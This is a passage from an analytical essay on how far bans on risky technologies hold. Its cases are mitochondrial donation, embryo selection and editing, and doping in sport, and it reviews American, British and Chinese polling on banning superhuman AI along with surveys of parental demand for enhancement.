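In mitochondrial donation, doctors combine the main DNA from the mother's egg with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. Mitochondria are small structures in our cells with their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children, so the FDA treats the American restriction as covering the procedure. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced that a boy had been born this way from an embryo Zhang had transferred in Mexico.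 The FDA told him in 2017 to stop marketing the procedure, but nobody prosecuted him.

Britain legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015 under strict licensing, and doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025. The American restriction seems to have kept the procedure out of American clinics, but Americans who could travel were still able to get it. If enough doctors come to think embryo editing is safe, it too could be restricted in some countries but available to people who can travel to others.

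### Choosing embryos instead of editing them

Several companies rank IVF embryos by genetic scores for traits such as IQ and height, and parents in the United States can already buy this service legally. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that one of the companies, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and claimed that parents could have a child with an IQ more than six points higher as a result.

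The expected gain depends on how many embryos the parents have and how well the score predicts the trait. A simple formula is

gain = *E* × σ × √(*R*² ÷ 2)

Here σ is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ, and *R*² is the share of the differences between people that the score predicts. *E* is how far the best of several random draws usually lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The formula halves *R*² because the scores of siblings vary only about half as much as those of unrelated people. Compared with choosing an embryo at random, the average gain in IQ points is:

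| Share of IQ differences that the score predicts | 5 embryos | 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 15% | 4.8 | 6.3 |

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that selecting embryos with the polygenic scores then available would produce an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres in height. Scores have improved since, and a claimed gain of six IQ points is possible if the score is very good and the parents have ten usable embryos. Many couples have far fewer, and some transferred embryos never become a baby.

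The result for any one child is very uncertain. Siblings differ a lot in IQ for reasons the scores don't measure. If the average gain is 2.8 points, the chosen child has only about a 57 percent chance of scoring higher than a sibling chosen at random. Part of a score's apparent accuracy may come from the homes people grow up in, which makes the score less useful for comparing embryos with the same parents. Most scores predict less accurately for people without European ancestry.

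A ban on editing doesn't stop embryo selection, which is currently the more practical way to raise intelligence. Thousands of genes have tiny effects on intelligence, and the Columbia team edited at most two targets at once, so editing can't yet raise it. Selection might raise it slightly, though it can't give a child a variant that neither parent has, and each extra embryo adds less than the last.

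Embryo selection would also be harder to ban. When a clinic reads an embryo's genome to look for a disease, anyone with the data can use it to calculate a score for height or IQ. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by such scores, but *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some patients were asking British clinics for their embryos' data and sending it to an American company. The patients then knew which embryo ranked highest, and a clinic couldn't easily tell why they preferred it.

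### Doping in sport

Sport has the most heavily policed enhancement ban. Athletes have to give urine and blood samples, often without warning, and a first serious offence usually brings a four-year suspension. Laboratories find a banned substance in about 1 percent of samples.

Anonymous surveys suggest that far more athletes cheat than drug tests catch. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Rolf Ulrich and colleagues (2018) questioned 2,167 athletes at the 2011 world athletics championships and that year's Pan-Arab Games. Chance decided whether each athlete answered a harmless question or one about doping, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Suppose a third of athletes get a harmless question that half of them would answer yes, and 46 percent of all answers are yes. The harmless question accounts for about 17 of those 46 percentage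 points. The other 29 come from the two thirds who were asked about doping, so about 44 percent of that group admitted it.

| Competition | Estimated share who doped in the past year | Share of tests that were positive |
|---|---|---|
| World championships | 44% | 0.5% |
| Pan-Arab Games | 57% | 3.6% |

The two columns aren't fully comparable, because the survey asked about a whole year and many drugs leave the body within days. Athletes who answered at random would also push the estimate towards half. Ulrich and colleagues tested for several kinds of false answer and thought an overestimate unlikely. A later study of blood samples from the same world championships estimated that about 18 percent of athletes had used blood doping. That is still far above the rate of positive tests, though it covers only one kind of doping.

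Doping is harder to stop when the authorities help athletes do it. An investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency found that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had benefited from a state scheme between 2011 and 2015. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officials passed dirty urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night and replaced them with clean ones. The scheme came to light mainly through insiders, including Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow laboratory. Russia's formal punishment was fairly mild, since many of its athletes could still compete under a neutral name.

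The doping ban may still limit how much athletes take, because those who fear a test probably use smaller doses. The women's world records in the shot put and discus date from 1987 and 1988, before surprise testing became common, and nobody had beaten them by the end of 2025.

The Enhanced Games, which scheduled their first competition for May 2026 in Las Vegas, offer athletes a way around the ban by letting them take performance-enhancing drugs under medical supervision. The organisers promised $1 million for beating certain world records. In 2025 World Aquatics, which governs swimming, responded with a rule that lets it exclude anyone who takes part in such events. The threat of exclusion deters swimmers because most of them still want to compete at the Olympics. It would be much less effective if the rival event offered enough money and prestige.

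### How much the law has prevented

Authorities punished the only confirmed breach of the bans on gene-edited babies, but they did not prevent any of the three births that resulted. Nobody knows how many other breaches they have missed, because no country routinely checks IVF babies for edits. Sports authorities do routinely test athletes for doping, and they still miss most of it.

The law has probably prevented some births from edited embryos in countries where companies have money and embryos and say openly that they want to proceed. Origin and Preventive still work only in the laboratory, and an American clinic that transferred an edited embryo would risk its business. But the legal restrictions in the United States have hardly changed since 2015, while embryo-editing companies became prominent only around 2025, when the technique had improved. This timing suggests that the danger to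 the child restrained people at least as much as the law did. Few doctors wanted to attempt a pregnancy that might produce a sick baby, and few parents would have paid for one when embryo testing was available.

Fear of harming a customer's own child is an unusually strong safeguard. Athletes accept some danger to themselves in return for winning, and bans on doping hold much less well. AI companies differ from both cases, because a model that is dangerous to the public may still be useful to its buyers.

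## What surveys and forecasts say about support and demand

Politicians are more likely to ban something if voters want them to, and a ban is easier to enforce if few people want to buy what it forbids. Polls on AI mostly measure voter support. Surveys about embryos also give some indication of demand, because the customers would be ordinary parents.

### American polls on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which hosts the call for a prohibition and so has an interest in the result, published one of the most detailed polls. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In the survey, 64 percent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI ever, or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

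The 64 percent combines supporters of a ban with supporters of a moratorium. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, shows that 30 percent said "never", which leaves about 34 percent who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe.

Before answering the poll, people read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and said many researchers think such a system could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. Voters who hadn't read this might answer differently. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause, so at least 37 percent must have supported both.

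Three more polls followed within about two weeks in September 2026, after Sanders and Casar had announced their bill:

- Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill's pause and ban. According to Common Dreams, 68 percent supported them and 25 percent opposed them.
- Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico whether to pause AI development or continue it. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 percent chose a pause, 31 percent chose to continue and 22 percent didn't know.
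- YouGov questioned 2,051 adults for CBS. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

The polls probably differ because they asked different questions, since opinion is unlikely to have changed this much in two weeks. The Data for Progress question described a pause until guardrails were in place, which sounds milder than simply stopping. In the CBS poll, people who were uneasy about AI could choose a slowdown instead.

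### The alternative to a ban

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that favours caution, directly tested the effect of the alternative in a survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The "ban" it described was a broad moratorium that would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's "for the time being", until research had proved that such systems would be safe.

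| Choice offered | Ban | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

At least 42 percent of these voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's own report, concludes that support for the ban mostly reflects opposition to having no rules.

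That seems right, but the guardrails option was very attractive. It described measures to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Anyone who believed these measures would work had little reason to want a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt because they think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and voters who heard that argument might choose differently.

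In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Democrats and Republicans gave almost identical answers. This condition is close to a moratorium on superintelligence, yet it had about four times as much support as a ban did when guardrails were the alternative. The question was easy to agree with because it included no rival policy or opposing argument.

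### Questions that mention China

Opponents of a ban often say it would let China win. Pollsters have tested versions of this argument, but mostly in questions about regulation rather than a ban. Gallup asked its question with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who also co-wrote the proposal to deter superintelligence through sabotage. Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, and Napolitan News Service (2026) polled 1,000 in March 2026.

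| Pollster | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop AI as quickly as possible: 9% |
| Fox News | Develop AI carefully: about 80% | Move fast to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Napolitan News Service | Light regulation is the bigger risk: 43% | Strict regulation that might let China lead is the bigger risk: 33% |

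Mentioning China doesn't seem to reduce support for caution much by itself. Support was lower when pollsters raised the possibility that strict rules would make the United States lose its lead. But the polls also offered different answer choices, so the gap may have other causes. For example, 23 percent of Napolitan's respondents weren't sure.

A larger survey found more willingness to give up the lead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In a Change Research survey a year earlier, however, a majority wanted to protect America's lead and slow China down. Voters apparently want both stricter rules and an American lead, and they would have to choose between them if the United States adopted a ban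 alone.

If China also obeyed a treaty, the United States could restrict AI without falling behind. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 50 percent said yes, while 23 percent preferred to build powerful AI quickly and outpace China.

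But Americans are more divided about working with other governments. In May 2026, Fox News found that 51 percent of registered voters wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 percent wanted the United States to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it. In an AI Policy Institute poll, after reading that China might continue without restrictions, 55 percent of people favoured shared safety standards and 26 percent opposed them. Republicans favoured the standards by 49 to 33 percent. The division between the parties matters more for a treaty than for an ordinary law, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

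The prospect of losing benefits also weakens support for a complete stop. Respondents in the CBS News poll mentioned medical advances as well as China. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 58 percent called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, although most of the sample wanted to wait or never build it. The pollsters did not ask how many years people would wait for a cure.

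### How much voters care

Concern about AI may have grown less than the headline figures suggest. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent of Americans thought AI development was too fast in 2023. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports 64 percent in an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. But 19 percent of the 2023 sample were uncertain, compared with hardly anyone in 2026. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought development was too fast rose only from about 60 to about 65 percent.

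People can support a ban in a poll without giving anything up. A better test would be whether they would accept slower economic growth for it, or vote against a candidate they otherwise liked. Just before the November elections, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. This is weak evidence that voters wanted a ban, because the Los Angeles Times had reported a month earlier that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI.

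Weakly held opinions can strengthen quickly. Lakshya Jain, director of political data at the American magazine The Argument, recalled in a discussion it published that polls hadn't shown how much the end of the constitutional right to abortion would hurt Republicans until the right was gone. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI important to voters.

### Opinion abroad and among researchers

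British voters also seem to favour a ban. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for Control AI, which campaigns for a ban, 60 percent of respondents wanted to outlaw AI smarter than humans. The British government still refuses to support a ban, so a majority in a poll clearly isn't enough to change its position.

There is much less evidence from China, though its participation matters far more. There seems to be no sound poll of the Chinese public on banning superintelligence. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But the online sample in China was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people who like current AI products don't necessarily want superintelligence. China's leaders don't have to win elections, so their own beliefs about the danger probably matter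 more than public opinion.

AI researchers are more divided than the American public. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 and asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Roughly a third chose slower progress, slightly more chose faster, and the rest chose the current speed. These answers don't show a scientific consensus in favour of stopping. The survey didn't ask about a ban, and it took place before the incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed.

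### How many parents want enhancement

The most useful survey on enhancement is by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2023. They asked several thousand Americans to imagine they were already having IVF and could use a free, safe service to slightly raise their child's chance of attending a top college. More than a third said they would probably choose an embryo by its genetic score, and more than a quarter said they would probably edit one. About two thirds said they would use a course to prepare their child for the college entrance test.

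The researchers told some people that few others used the service and told the rest that nearly everyone did. The second group was more willing to use it. This supports the earlier suggestion that parents who openly broke a ban would encourage others to do the same.

About 100,000 babies a year are conceived through IVF at American clinics. If a third of their parents wanted to select for educational prospects, a ban would have to stop the parents of more than 30,000 babies a year from doing so. Actual demand might be much lower, since selection costs money and many couples have too few embryos to choose among. It could also be higher if the service persuaded fertile couples to use IVF.

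People are much more willing to accept embryo screening and gene editing for preventing disease than for choosing other traits. In a 2024 survey of American adults, Furrer and colleagues found that about three quarters approved of ranking embryos by their risk of physical illness, while only about a third approved of ranking them by behavioural or physical traits. In a Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries and territories from 2019 and 2020, typically about 70 percent of people thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but only 14 percent thought so if the aim was to make the baby more intelligent. India was an exception, with a majority in favour of both.

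In most of these places, then, voters might support a ban on enhancement but not the broader ban on all heritable editing that many countries now have. But approval doesn't predict behaviour very well. Some parents who disapprove of selecting for intelligence might still look at the scores if a clinic had already calculated them.

### Forecasts

There seems to be no sound published forecast of an international ban on superintelligence, an enforced pause or the birth of more gene-edited children. A useful forecast would need precise terms and a reasonable number of forecasters with a record of accuracy. The public's expectations are a poor substitute because most people have never had to test such predictions. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 67 percent expected someone to develop superhuman AI, and 23 percent expected technical limits or governments to prevent it.

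Even good forecasters need a question that defines what counts as a ban. A question about "an AI agreement" might resolve "yes" because of Trump and Xi's reported understanding on military decisions, which doesn't ban any research. A question about a treaty capping training compute would be much more informative.

Births of gene-edited children are also hard to forecast because forecasters can be scored only on births that become public. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that another edited child will be born by 2030 and, if one is, a 50 percent chance that anyone finds out by then. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would put the chance of a confirmed birth at 20 percent, and a reader who took that as the chance of a breach would underestimate it by half.
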